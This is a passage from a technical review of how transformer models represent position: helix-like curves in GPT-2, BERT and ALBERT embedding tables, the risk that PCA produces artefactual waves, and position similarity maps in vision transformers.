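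The evidence for paired waves is stronger for ALBERT than for BERT. Wennberg and Henter plotted components only from ALBERT and published a Fourier analysis only for albert-base-v2. In BERT, 35 to 47 per cent of the variance lies outside the top ten components. This fits Wang and Chen's finding that it takes many more directions to account for most of the content of BERT's table than of GPT-2's. Average activations inside the models differ in a similar way. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) reports a more complex circular shape for BERT than for the other models it plots.

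### Three dimensions, ten or many

These studies analysed different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about how many dimensions the curve occupies. Yedidia needed three directions, Wennberg and Henter needed about ten, and Ning and colleagues describe GPT-2's helix as high-dimensional.

| Source | Vectors analysed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Yedidia | GPT-2 small's table, without position 0 | Three directions hold about 90% of the variance |
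| Wennberg and Henter | Tables of eight ALBERT and four BERT models | Ten directions hold 53% to about 100% |
| Ning and colleagues | Averaged activations from GPT-2's middle layers | A pattern is visible along all six directions plotted |

The first two rows differ mostly because the models do. Measured the same way, the share held by the top three directions is about 90 per cent in GPT-2 small, 44 per cent in albert-base-v2 and 23 to 28 per cent in the BERT models. Leaving out position 0 may have raised GPT-2's figure slightly, but it can't explain a gap this large.

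Ning and colleagues ran PCA on GPT-2's activations, not on its position embedding table, although they describe their plot as showing the model's positional embeddings. They ran GPT-2 on 128 passages from old books, each 1,024 tokens long, and recorded the residual stream in the middle layers. They scaled each activation vector to length 1, averaged the vectors over passages and layers, and reduced the result to six dimensions with a version of PCA that does not subtract the mean. All 15 pairwise plots of these dimensions showed a clear pattern across positions.

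By the middle layers the model has changed the vectors it started with, so the plots may include structure that attention added. A visible pattern also doesn't show how much variance a direction holds. The fifth and sixth directions could trace neat curves while holding one per cent of the variance each, which is compatible with Yedidia's 90 per cent in three. There is also some doubt about which model the plots come from. The paper names GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, but numbers its blocks from 0 to 11, which fits the 12 blocks of GPT-2 small and not the 36 of GPT-2 Large.

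The number of coordinates a curve uses can differ from the number of dimensions it spans. *positional encoding visualization* (2022) sorted the 768 columns of a GPT-2 table by size and counted about 200 active ones, with the first 100 the most active, though the count depends on the plot's settings. A helix that lies in three dimensions can still involve 200 coordinates if its three directions are tilted relative to the coordinate axes. An ideal helix is also one-dimensional in the sense that a single number specifies any point on it. For this reason, Wennberg and Henter note that PCA gives only an upper bound on the dimension of a curved shape.

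### How common the curve is

Later work has reproduced the periodic pattern in GPT-2 but not in every model with a learned table. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, computed cosine similarities between the position vectors of several model families:

- In GPT-2 the similarity oscillates smoothly with distance at every size, including gpt2-xl. That is consistent with Yedidia's faint helix for gpt2-xl, since cosine similarity uses all the coordinates and his plot only three directions.
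- In Galactica, a family trained on academic papers, the smaller models oscillate, while the largest one they examined, with 6.7 billion parameters, comes closer to a plain decline.
- In OPT, trained on general text, the model with 350 million parameters resembles GPT-2. The smallest model and the larger ones do not.
- CodeParrot uses the GPT-2 design but learned from Python code. Its small model has a periodic pattern different from GPT-2's, and its large model differs from both.

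Luo and Love also examined copies of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on neuroscience articles. In these models, the similarity between position embeddings falls weakly with distance up to about 450 tokens, dips below zero and then returns to zero. The same architecture can thus produce quite different curves depending on the training data. Luo and Love doubt that the oscillations mirror the structure of text, because the peaks fall at different distances in different models. They leave open whether the oscillations are useful or a by-product of training.

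In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) describe an ordinary learned position table that is not smooth. It comes from one of the small BERT-like models they trained with 512 positions. Two components hold 23.4 per cent of the table's variance, and these consist mostly of high-frequency waves, with under 0.2 per cent of their strength in the lowest frequencies.

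In a second model they gave position its own 48 coordinates, separate from the token's 720. Two components hold 94.1 per cent of the variance, and nearly all their strength is in the four lowest frequency bands, so the curve bends gently and makes at most a turn or two. They take this to mean that position is a simple signal once a model no longer has to mix it with meaning. But the comparison changes two things at once, because the second model also adjusts its attention logits by the offset between tokens, as T5 does. Its position table therefore doesn't have to separate neighbouring positions as much.

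The first model still represents position despite its jagged table. Lequeu and colleagues could predict a token's position from that model's early activations, explaining 99 per cent of the variance. This test was easier than Wang and Chen's because it held out documents rather than positions. Because the table has 512 vectors in 720 dimensions, they can all be linearly independent. If they are, a linear formula can assign any number to any position, whether or not the vectors form a curve. Wang and Chen held out positions, so their regression could succeed only if the vectors varied regularly from one position to the next.

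### Models with no table to plot

In a comment under Yedidia's post, one reader shared similar plots for Mistral 7B and Pythia 14M and reported that both models, unlike GPT-2, seemed to use all their dimensions. Another reader pointed out that these models use rotary embeddings and have no table of position vectors. The first reader agreed and thought the plots probably showed the rotary embeddings instead. The plots are not evidence that Mistral or Pythia has a more complicated position curve than GPT-2, because rotary models don't add position vectors to their token vectors.

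Position can still leave a trace in a rotary model's activations. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) estimates this trace for Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The method feeds each model 32 sequences of 128 tokens, averages the mid-network residual stream at each position and subtracts the overall average. Every token after the opening marker is random, so only position varies systematically, unlike in Lu and Guo's averages over real sentences.

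Ning and colleagues made similar plots for LLaMA, another rotary model, by averaging over real books. The early positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud, and the pattern faded after the first few directions. They could not tell whether the pattern came from the rotations or from attention itself, whose outputs may become more alike as each token averages over more predecessors. For GPT-2, they could have answered such a question by inspecting the model's table of learned position embeddings.

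## Why training bends the position curve, and what PCA adds

GPT-2's design does not require neighbouring positions to have similar vectors, so the curve in its table needs an explanation. There are four main candidates. Attention heads may have to attend to tokens a fixed distance back. Training may penalise long position vectors. The statistics of text may depend only on the offset between words. Finally, training may make the table smooth, and smooth curves consist mostly of slow waves. These explanations are compatible, and most of the evidence for them is indirect. PCA complicates the question because it produces sine-like components from almost any smooth sequence of vectors, including random ones.

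### Looking back a fixed number of tokens

Many patterns in text depend on the distance between two words rather than on their absolute positions. For example, a head that attends to the previous token is useful at every position, but it has to use the same matrix *M* at all of them. If the position vectors lie on circles, one rotation in *M* moves every vector back *k* places, as with the sinusoidal encoding, so training should favour this arrangement.

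A head can favour a position in the middle of the range only if the position curve bends, because attention compares positions through inner products. If the positions lay on a straight line, *p*ₜ = *c* + *tv*, moving back *k* places would still be a fixed shift, since it would always mean subtracting *kv*. But for a given query, *p*ₜ*Mp*ₛᵀ would change at a constant rate with the key's position *s*, so it would be largest at one end of the range. The head could favour the first token or the current one, but not the previous token over the tokens on both sides of it. With a curve such as *p*ₜ = (1, *t*, *t*²), a head can produce the logit 2(*t* − *k*)*s* − *s*², which is largest at *s* = *t* − *k*.

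The need to look back therefore explains why the table bends, but a parabola would meet that need as well as a circle. *Absolute Position Embedding Learns Sinusoid-like Waves for Attention Based on Relative Position* (Yamamoto and Matsuzaki, 2023) reports that sinusoid-like components of learned position embeddings pass into the queries and keys, where they concentrate attention on nearby tokens at specific offsets. This is some evidence that heads use the waves once they exist, but it doesn't establish that training produced the waves because they are useful.

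### Limited room for long vectors

Lines and parabolas both need long vectors, which is a practical problem. Suppose neighbouring positions must be at least a distance δ apart for a head to distinguish them. A straight run of 1,024 positions is then at least 1,023δ long, and its ends are more than 500δ from the origin even if the run is centred there.

Training tends to discourage long position vectors. The longer a position vector is, the smaller the token vector's share of their sum after layer normalisation. Many training runs also use *weight decay*, which pulls every weight towards zero. If the position vectors must stay within a distance *R* of the origin, a straight stretch can be at most 2*R* long, and any longer curve has to bend.

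Layer normalisation can also bend a line directly. When the position vector dominates the sum, rescaling projects the line onto an arc of less than half a circle. The projected positions can support a peak in the middle, but all 1,024 lie within less than 180 degrees, so neighbours are on average less than 0.18 degrees apart, compared with 34 degrees on ALBERT's fastest circle.

But lack of room cannot explain why the curve is smooth. In 768 dimensions, 1,024 random vectors of equal length are nearly at right angles to one another, so they are far apart without being long. The argument works only if we also assume that nearby positions should have similar vectors, and that assumption has to come from one of the other explanations.

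The fairly steady length of GPT-2's position vectors is also weak evidence for this explanation, because a random walk that serves no purpose can produce it too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a walk in which each step adds noise and shrinks the current vector by a fraction α. In high dimensions, such a walk moves outwards until the shrinkage balances the noise, then wanders at a nearly constant distance from the origin. For noise steps of length 1, this distance is 1/√(α(2 − α)), or about 5 when α = 0.02.

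### Statistics that depend only on offset

The data explanation has the most developed mathematics, although its theorems are about words. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) set out to explain why language models represent the months as a circle and historical years as a curved line. They worked with word embeddings, the vectors that methods such as word2vec assign to words based on which words appear near each other.

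For two words *i* and *j* with probabilities *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ, and a probability *P*ᵢⱼ of appearing near each other, they define

*M\**ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ).

This is positive when the words appear together more often than chance would predict. Earlier work showed that training produces word vectors whose inner products approximate *M\**. Karkada and colleagues assume that, within a family of words such as the months, the ratio *P*ᵢⱼ/*P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ depends only on the distance between the two words on the calendar. *M\** then also depends only on distance, so the Gram matrix of the word vectors is translation-invariant.

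Their first theorem covers evenly spaced families that wrap round, as the months do. If *x* runs from −1 to 1 over one cycle, the principal coordinates of the word at *x* come in pairs,

√λₙ cos(π*nx*) and √λₙ sin(π*nx*),

up to a common factor. Here λₙ is the strength of the *n*th wave in the Fourier transform of *M\** as a function of distance. Each pair forms a circle. The reasoning is the same as for the four points on a circle in the first section, extended to any number of points.

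Families with two ends, such as years, instead form an open curve with ripples when *M\** decays exponentially with distance, as exp(−|Δ*x*|/σ). Karkada and colleagues solve this case and find that each frequency *k* appears only once, as either a sine or a cosine, with variance proportional to 2σ/(1 + σ²*k*²). The waves do not complete whole numbers of cycles, and the slowest have the most variance.

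Karkada and colleagues found that vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of a large language model agreed well with these predictions. The months formed a loop and the years an open curve, and for 48 US states the leading components varied slowly across the map. In another test, they deleted all month–month entries from the *M\** matrix of a 25,000-word vocabulary. The months still formed a circle in the right order ("May" was left out of the plot). Other seasonal words can supply the missing information. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August".

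*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from shifts to other symmetries, such as the rotations of a sphere. If a group of symmetries leaves the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, the word vectors consist of that group's irreducible representations, its basic building blocks. For shifts around a cycle, these are sine and cosine waves. The table shows the paper's tests on three kinds of data.

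| Family | Symmetry | Average cosine between predicted and actual vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Months in Wikipedia text | shifts round the year | 0.96 |
| 24 major and minor chords in Bach chorales | transposition and inversion | 0.98 |
| Celestial objects in astronomy books | rotations of a sphere | 0.55 |

Their control for the months, with shuffled labels, scored 0.35. They also checked the assumption itself and found that the average statistic at each distance predicts the values for individual pairs of months with an *R*² of 0.87.

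Neither paper studies position tables, so extending their results to GPT-2 is an inference. It also requires a statistic other than co-occurrence, because every full-length training text contains each position exactly once, which makes all pairs of positions co-occur equally often. One candidate is how much the token at one position helps to predict what follows another. This statistic may well depend mainly on the offset between the two positions, but neither paper proves that it determines the table.

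Positions also have two ends, so they resemble years more than months. A shift by one place moves the last position off the table. If the exponential case applied, we would expect single waves of decreasing size, but Wennberg and Henter found paired waves in ALBERT. Paired waves would require a statistic that oscillates with distance. Luo and Love's comparisons show that the training data matter, but not which statistic is responsible.

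### Smoothness as a sufficient cause

*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, by Song and Zhong, offers a more general account. It studies *positional mean vectors*, which are the average activations at each position over many texts, minus the overall average. Its first theorem says that if the Gram matrix of these vectors changes smoothly from entry to entry, a small number of slow cosine waves can reproduce most of it. For *T* positions and any whole numbers *k* ≤ *T* and *m* ≥ 1, there is a *k* × *k* matrix *B* such that

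(1/*T*) ‖*G* − *F*ₖ*B*(*F*ₖ*B*)ᵀ‖ ≤ 6/(8*k*)ᵐ × max |Δ⁽ᵐ·ᵐ⁾*G̃*|.

Here *G* is the Gram matrix, and the columns of *F*ₖ are *k* slow cosine waves. The double bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. *G̃* is *G* extended beyond its edges by its mirror images. Δ⁽ᵐ·ᵐ⁾ takes differences between adjacent entries *m* times along both rows and columns, multiplying by *T*² each time. If these scaled differences stay bounded, the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/*k*ᵐ.

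Song and Zhong assume that the position vectors have length 1 and sum to zero. More importantly, they assume smoothness, so their theorem cannot explain why training produces smoothness. They attribute it to natural language, partly because a model they trained on addition had a jagged Gram matrix.

The bound is also loose. A curve that moves at a steady speed has a kink where its mirror image begins, so for *m* of 2 or more the differences grow with *T*. For one turn around a circle with *m* = 1, the largest difference is about (2π)², or 39.5. The bound then allows an error larger than the size of *G* until *k* reaches about 60, even though one sine and one cosine describe the circle exactly. The theorem gives a good reason to expect slow waves, but not a useful estimate of how many.

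An experiment on astronomical data shows that smoothness can be enough. In *Inducing Fourier Geometry*, Kamai, Bronstein and Perets (2026) trained a model to combine six surveys of stars, with a penalty that pulled together the vectors of stars with similar temperature and surface gravity. The penalty did not involve waves. In the Gram matrix along the temperature scale, the share of off-diagonal variation that depended only on the difference in temperature was 0.92 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. The share fell to 0.39 when they shuffled the temperatures and gravities among the stars before applying the penalty.

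With the correct temperatures, the leading components were waves with one, two, three and four sign changes. Such a penalty should produce waves because, among uncorrelated coordinates with fixed variance, cosines of half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half cycles and so on change least between neighbouring points. If something else in a language model's training made neighbouring positions similar, the model would learn a smooth curve with sine-like components without a special penalty, whether or not attention used those components as angles.

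### Waves from a random walk

PCA can find waves even in data with no designed structure, which strengthens the sceptical case. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein wanted to understand why PCA plots of neural network weights during training often trace smooth loops. They ran PCA on a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The first component was half a cycle of a cosine, the second a full cycle, the third 1.5 cycles, and so on. Plotted against each other, these waves trace looping figures called *Lissajous curves*.

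The cause is the Gram matrix, which holds the inner products between points on the walk. In high dimensions, the random steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, so if each step has length 1, the inner product of two points is close to the number of steps they share. For the points reached after 30 and 50 steps, it is about 30. The matrix is therefore nearly the same for every such walk, and once we subtract the average vector from each point, its eigenvectors are cosines. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein prove that, for a long walk, component *k* holds a share 6/(π²*k*²) of the variance, which is 61, 15 and 7 per cent for the first three.

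A plot of the first component against the second shows half a cycle against a full cycle, which forms an arch like the one Lu and Guo plotted for raw sinusoidal vectors. The arch alone isn't enough to distinguish those vectors, which contain circles, from a random walk, which doesn't.

Neuroscientists have run into related problems with PCA. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's 2023 paper about "phantom oscillations" in PCA, warns that PCA optimises a specific statistical feature of the data, which need not match the most intuitive explanation. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which every neuron has the same single bump of activity, shifted slightly in time. The shifts add components that resemble the bump's first and second derivatives, which swing above and below zero even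 though the bump itself does not oscillate. A position table could produce similar components if its coordinates were slightly shifted copies of one smooth shape.

The artefact can also have the same shape as a curve that comes from the data. In the random walk with a pull towards the origin, once the walk has reached its steady distance, the inner product of two points is multiplied by 1 − α for each step between them. Karkada and colleagues assume the same exponential decay for families with two ends. The two cases have the same Gram matrix, up to scale, and therefore the same shape, so a plot cannot show whether the similarity between neighbours came from the statistics of text or from a random process.

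### Checks that separate a helix from a smooth random curve

The table compares circles to the two random walks in the case where the circles have no drift and the walk with a pull has reached its steady distance.

| Measurement | Circles with several full turns | Random walk | Random walk with a pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of components | nearly equal within each pair | 61%, 15%, 7% and falling | falls gradually |
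| Distance from the origin | constant | grows | nearly constant |
| Inner products depend only on offset? | yes | no | nearly |
| Similarity as the offset grows | can fall and rise again | falls | falls towards zero |

A constant radius and a Gram matrix that depends only on offset rule out the plain random walk, but not the walk with a pull. Kamai and colleagues similarly warn that a high offset-only score does not exclude a matched process whose statistics vary along the scale. Failing these two checks does not rule out a helix either, because a helix with real drift would fail both.

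Equal variances are more informative, provided the curve makes several turns. On a circle of radius 1, four and a half turns give variances of 0.500 and 0.495 along the two axes. Half a turn gives 0.500 and 0.095, because a half circle is longer in one direction than in the other. A curve that follows a circle slowly can therefore fail this check.

The order of the frequencies also helps distinguish a random walk from a table built from a few circles. A random walk's principal components have half a cycle, then one, then one and a half, and so on, with variance decreasing at each step, while a table built from a few circles can have strong waves at some frequencies and almost nothing between them. Similarity that repeatedly rises and falls with distance also suggests circles, and it can be measured without PCA.

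Finally, we can compare a real table with simulated curves. To make the comparison fair, we would generate many random curves with the same number of positions and coordinates, adjust the pull so that neighbouring vectors are as similar as in the real table, and run the same PCA on each. Shuffling the table's positions gives a much easier test to pass, because it destroys the smoothness as well as any circles.

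### Applying the checks to published curves

ALBERT gives the strongest evidence of circles that are not an artefact of PCA. Its leading waves form pairs, and those of albert-base-v2 reach a frequency of 49 turns. In PCA of a random walk, such a wave would be the ninety-eighth component, with about 0.006 per cent of the variance. PCA of a smooth random curve would not rank it among the leading components either. The position table's nearly translation-invariant Gram matrix is also consistent with a set of circles, but would not be enough evidence by itself.

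GPT-2 is harder to judge because neither of the following measurements distinguishes a helix from a smooth random curve. The top three components hold about 90 per cent of the variance in its table, compared with 83 per cent for the random walk. Using windows of 512 positions, Song and Zhong found that waves of at most one cycle account for 95.4 per cent of the squared Fourier strength of the Gram matrix of GPT-2's positional mean vectors. The corresponding figure calculated from the random walk's variances is about 98 per cent, though without the rescaling to length 1 that they applied.

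The variances of single components offer slightly better evidence. Song and Zhong report a *stable rank*, the total variance divided by that of the largest component, of 2.05 for GPT-2's averaged input vectors. A perfect circle has a stable rank of 2, and a long random walk about 1.64. GPT-2's largest component therefore holds about 49 per cent of the variance. If the top three hold 90 per cent, the second must hold at least 20 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the random walk. This estimate is rough because Yedidia's 90 per cent covers 1,023 positions, and the first component could still be much larger than the second.

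The most convincing evidence for a circular part in GPT-2's position vectors is that the cosine similarity between the raw vectors oscillates, as Luo and Love measured. Neither random walk would produce this oscillation. The vectors' fairly steady lengths are consistent with circles, but also with a random walk that has a pull.

The stable rank of BERT's averaged input vectors is 9.19, so the largest component holds only about 11 per cent of the variance, far less than in a plain random walk. Either a walk with a strong pull or a combination of many circles could spread the variance that widely. We can't tell which describes BERT, because its pairs and gaps are unknown without a frequency analysis of its table.

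None of these studies compared a position table with equally smooth random curves. Yedidia also did not report each component's variance separately or test how far GPT-2's Gram matrix depends on offset alone. All three calculations need only the published weights. The comparison with random curves would be most informative for GPT-2, because Song and Zhong's figures suggest that its curve makes only about one turn in 512 positions, and PCA produces slow curves from noise more easily than fast ones.

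## Similarity maps of position embeddings in vision transformers

A text position is a single number, so the position vectors of a language model can form a curve. An image patch has a row and a column, and position vectors that captured both would form a surface. The standard vision transformer numbers its patches from left to right and top to bottom and adds one learned vector to each. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that when training starts, these vectors contain no information about where the patches lie, so the model has to learn any two-dimensional structure.

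### One tile for each patch

Dosovitskiy and colleagues showed this structure in a figure that later papers have often copied. The figure uses ViT-L/32, a large model that cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 32-by-32-pixel patches, giving 7 rows and 7 columns. The figure has 49 tiles, laid out like the patches. Each tile is a 7-by-7 grid showing the cosine similarity between one patch's position vector and those of all 49 patches. In the tile for row 2, column 3, the cell at row 2, column 3 compares the vector with itself, so its value is 1.

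The 49 tiles contain 2,401 cosines, which are the entries of the Gram matrix of the position embeddings after each vector is scaled to length 1. Each tile shows one row of that matrix, arranged as a square. The figure doesn't use PCA, so it avoids the waves that PCA produces from smooth data.

Nearby patches have similar position embeddings, and so do patches in the same row or column, which produces a cross in each tile of the map. Waves sometimes appear in larger grids. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the pattern depends on training settings.

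Bountos, Michail and Papoutsis (2022), in *Learning from Synthetic InSAR with Vision Transformers*, found the same similarity between nearby patches and the same row-and-column pattern in a model that looks for signs of volcanic unrest in satellite radar images. This is weak evidence that radar images also produce the pattern. They started from pretrained weights and trained for only a few more epochs, so the model probably inherited its position embeddings.

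### Where the cross comes from

A simple construction reproduces the cross. Suppose the vector for row *r* and column *c* consists of a row code *u*ᵣ followed by a column code *v*꜀, each of length 1. The inner product of two such vectors is the inner product of their row codes plus that of their column codes. Each full vector has squared length 2, so the cosine similarity is the average of the two:

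½(*u*ᵣ · *u*ᵣ′ + *v*꜀ · *v*꜀′).

For example, suppose the codes of two rows have similarity 1 if the rows are the same, 0.6 if they are one apart, 0.2 if two apart and 0 beyond that, and the same holds for columns. The table shows the similarity between a patch and others below it and to its right.

| Rows apart | Same column | 1 column apart | 2 columns apart | 3 columns apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
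| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The arms of the cross are the patch's own row and column, where the similarity never falls below 0.5 because one of the two codes always matches exactly. Away from the arms, it falls to 0.

The arms of the cross depend on adding the row and column similarities. If we multiplied them instead, a patch three columns away in the same row would score 1 × 0 = 0, and the arms would fade. A smooth random surface with no preferred direction would give a round bright spot, because similarity would depend on straight-line distance. The cross therefore suggests, more strongly than similarity between nearby patches alone would, that the learned table is roughly a row part plus a column part.

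The row and column codes can differ in strength. If the column code is twice as long as the row code, column similarity has a weight of 0.8 in the average and row similarity has a weight of 0.2. In this example, patches in the same column then score at least 0.8, while patches in the same row can score as low as 0.2.

### Are hand-made two-dimensional encodings needless?

Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared several position encodings in ViT-B/16, which divides a 224-pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, by fitting a linear classifier to the model's outputs for five labelled images per class.

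| Position encoding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| "1D": one learned vector per patch | 64.2% |
| "2D": a learned row code joined to a learned column code | 64.0% |
| Relative: one learned vector per offset in the numbering | 64.0% |

Adding the position vectors again in every layer made little difference, with accuracies between 64.0 and 64.3 per cent. The paper says 2D encodings gave no gain because the ordinary table learns the layout of the image on its own. It also suggests that a 14-by-14 grid is small enough for any of these methods to learn easily.

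The label "1D" is slightly misleading, because an ordinary learned table has a separate vector for each of the 196 patches and so can reproduce any table that the 2D version can. The 2D version has only a fourteenth as many numbers to learn. Since it does about equally well, a table built only from row and column vectors seems to be enough for this task.

The relative encoding, by contrast, is one-dimensional. In a grid 14 patches wide, an offset of 13 can mean 13 columns to the right in the same row or one row down and one column to the left. The comparison therefore did not include a relative encoding that distinguishes rows from columns. It was also a fairly insensitive test, because removing position information altogether lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points.

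Fixed encodings provide a clearer test because training cannot change them. In *Position Embedding Needs an Independent Layer Normalization*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained DeiT-Ti, a vision transformer with about 5 million parameters, on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 67.70 per cent with a sinusoidal encoding of the patch number, 71.46 per cent with a sinusoidal encoding of the row and column, and 71.54 per cent with a learned table. Encoding the row and column thus raised accuracy by almost four points, and the learned table produced a similar gain without having two-dimensional structure built in. These results support Dosovitskiy and colleagues' inference.

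The inference fails in a harder setting. In *Long Range Arena*, a benchmark for transformers on long inputs, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020) flattened 32 by 32 pixel greyscale pictures into sequences of 1,024 pixels. A plain transformer classified 42.44 per cent of the test images correctly. Adding a two-dimensional relative encoding raised this to 61.72 per cent.

The added encoding both uses offsets and separates rows from columns, so part of that gain may come from the offsets rather than the separation. The plain model had also overfitted, with 69.45 per cent accuracy on its training images. With about 50,000 training images and over a thousand positions, it may not have had enough data to learn a good layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had at most a few hundred positions at that stage and trained their largest models on about 300 million images. A learned table can replace a hand-made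 2D encoding when the grid is small and the data plentiful, which is a narrower claim than their paper makes.

In Tay and colleagues' plain transformer, the learned position vectors also preserve closeness between pixels better vertically than horizontally. Flattening the image into a sequence cannot directly explain this, because a learned table has no built-in sense of sequence order, and renumbering the pixels would give the model an equivalent problem. If the order did have an effect, it might favour horizontal closeness, since pixels next to each other in a row are neighbours in the sequence, while pixels next to each other in a column are 32 places apart. The imbalance must come from the images or from chance in training.

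### How training and normalisation change the map

Training a model to recognise parts of images produces a different similarity map. In *Region-Aware Pretraining for Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers*, Kim, Angelova and Kuo (2023) designed RO-ViT to locate objects in large images after learning from smaller, captioned ones. During caption training, they enlarged the 14-by-14 position table to 64 by 64, cut out a random rectangle and shrank it back to 14 by 14 before adding it to the patches. RO-ViT therefore learned to treat each image as a region of a larger scene.

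Both the ordinary model and RO-ViT gave nearby patches similar vectors. But in the ordinary model, the tile for the top-left patch resembled the one for the bottom-right patch. RO-ViT's tiles had more distinct and concentrated patterns, with more values near 1 or −1, and their overall arrangement was more symmetrical around the centre.

Waves could explain why opposite corners resemble each other. If the row code and the column code each went round a circle once every 14 steps, opposite corners would have nearly the same vectors, because they are 13 steps apart in both directions and cos(2π × 13/14) is 0.90. This would be a two-dimensional version of the closed curves in some text models. Kim and colleagues did not run a frequency analysis, so this explanation is a guess.

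Yu and colleagues changed the similarity map without changing the position vectors. Layer normalisation standardises a vector, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. In an ordinary vision transformer, the same factors apply to the position and image parts of the sum. Their method, LaPE, keeps the two parts separate, gives position its own normalisation in each layer and adds the results just before attention.

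T2T-ViT-7 is a seven-layer model with a sinusoidal encoding of the patch number. The similarity map of the original encoding had only one-dimensional structure. After the second layer's ordinary normalisation, the map showed faint two-dimensional structure. With LaPE, which normalises the position encoding separately, the two-dimensional structure was clear.

It may seem odd that rescaling coordinates can add a dimension, but the sinusoidal formula makes it possible. In a grid 14 patches wide, the patch directly below another is 14 places later. If normalisation strengthens a sine-cosine pair with a wavelength of 14, that pair will match exactly at this offset. Combining it with an equally strong pair of wavelength 196 gives these similarities:

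- For the next patch to the right, (0.90 + 1.00)/2, or 0.95.
- For the patch seven places to the right, (−1.00 + 0.97)/2, or about −0.01.
- For the patch directly below, (1.00 + 0.90)/2, or 0.95.

The horizontal and vertical neighbours are now equally similar. The sinusoidal encoding has many sine-cosine pairs, so some have wavelengths close to 14, and training only has to increase their weights.

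The clearer map had little effect on T2T-ViT-7, whose accuracy rose from 71.69 to 71.88 per cent. DeiT-Ti with a one-dimensional sinusoidal encoding improved much more, from 67.70 to 72.22 per cent. But adding the same encoding again before every layer, without separate normalisation, raised that model's accuracy to 70.66 per cent, about two thirds of the full gain.

LaPE's separate normalisation raised the accuracy of DeiT-Ti with a learned table from 71.54 to 73.26 per cent. Without LaPE, the similarity map looked much the same from the second layer to the eighth. With it, the bright region around each patch widened with depth, and almost the whole map was white by the last layer. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a progression from local to global position information.

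### A sheet that flattens into a line

A map of the input table also cannot show what happens to position information inside the network. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) follows this information through the layers of two 12-layer models: a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled images and Meta's DINOv2, trained on unlabelled images.

The method first averages the activations at each patch position over 5,000 ImageNet photographs, as Song and Zhong did for positions in text. Subtracting this positional mean vector from an individual activation at the same position leaves the *content residual*, the part that varies from one image to another.

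To check the separation, the researchers trained linear classifiers to identify a patch's location. Classifiers trained on the full activations were nearly perfect in the early layers of both models. In layers 5 to 8, accuracy fell faster in the supervised model than in DINOv2, and in the deepest layers it was about 20 per cent in both, compared with about half a per cent for random guessing. Classifiers trained on the content residual did no better than chance. This is almost guaranteed, because the subtraction makes the average residual the same at every location, and a linear classifier mainly uses differences in averages.

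The researchers then ran PCA on the positional mean vectors in each layer and plotted the top three components. In DINOv2, the patches formed a nearly flat sheet in every layer, with neighbouring patches next to each other. In the supervised model, the sheet gradually narrowed to almost a line by layer 5.

This collapse is more a loss of variance than of information. The supervised model's activations still reveal location well above chance after layer 5, so some position information must remain in directions with too little variance to show in the plot. One direction may also have grown much larger than the others. Photographs usually have their subject in the middle, and a model that learns to name the subject may respond more strongly there. Averaging over photographs would then produce a large difference between centre and edge even if the model's use of the position table had not changed.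 The study did not separate these possibilities, but a run on images without a typical layout could help to do so.

The two models differ in more than whether they were trained with labels. DINOv2 divides the image into 256 smaller patches instead of 196, and has four extra tokens for storing information. With only one model of each kind, we can't attribute the difference to labels alone. The researchers suggest that keeping the sheet helps DINOv2 recognise whole shapes, because it can combine what a part is with where it is. This explanation fits earlier findings that DINOv2 handles shape better, but it is an interpretation of the geometry, not a demonstrated cause.

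### What happens at a new resolution

A learned table has a fixed number of position vectors, so a larger image cut into patches of the same size needs a larger table. Dosovitskiy and colleagues computed the extra vectors by *interpolation*, taking weighted averages of the nearest learned vectors in the two-dimensional grid. Kim and colleagues went from 224 to 1,024 pixels per side with 16-pixel patches, which enlarged the table from 14 by 14 to 64 by 64. Researchers also use interpolation in language models, where positions have only one dimension.

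The new table covers the whole image, but neighbouring embeddings are closer together, so a step that used to span one patch now spans about 4.6. A head that learned to attend to the patch immediately to the right would favour a place about 73 pixels away instead of 16, and its attention peak would be blurrier.

Averaging also shortens vectors. In the row-plus-column example, a point midway between four patches gets a vector about 11 per cent shorter than theirs. Averaging shrinks short waves more than long ones. Halfway between two patches, a wave with a wavelength of 14 patches loses about 3 per cent of its height, while one with a wavelength of 4 patches loses 29 per cent.

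Direct measurements of this damage are hard to find in these studies. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report that raising the image resolution during fine-tuning, a further round of training on the target task, improved accuracy on ImageNet. But fine-tuning can repair the position table, and higher-resolution images contain more detail, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of interpolation.

Kim and colleagues provide the closest estimate. They measured their detector's average precision on rare object types, for which its training data had no labelled boxes. Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how often its detections are correct, and higher is better.

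| Position encoding during caption training | Score after fine-tuning | Score with the image model frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | not reported |
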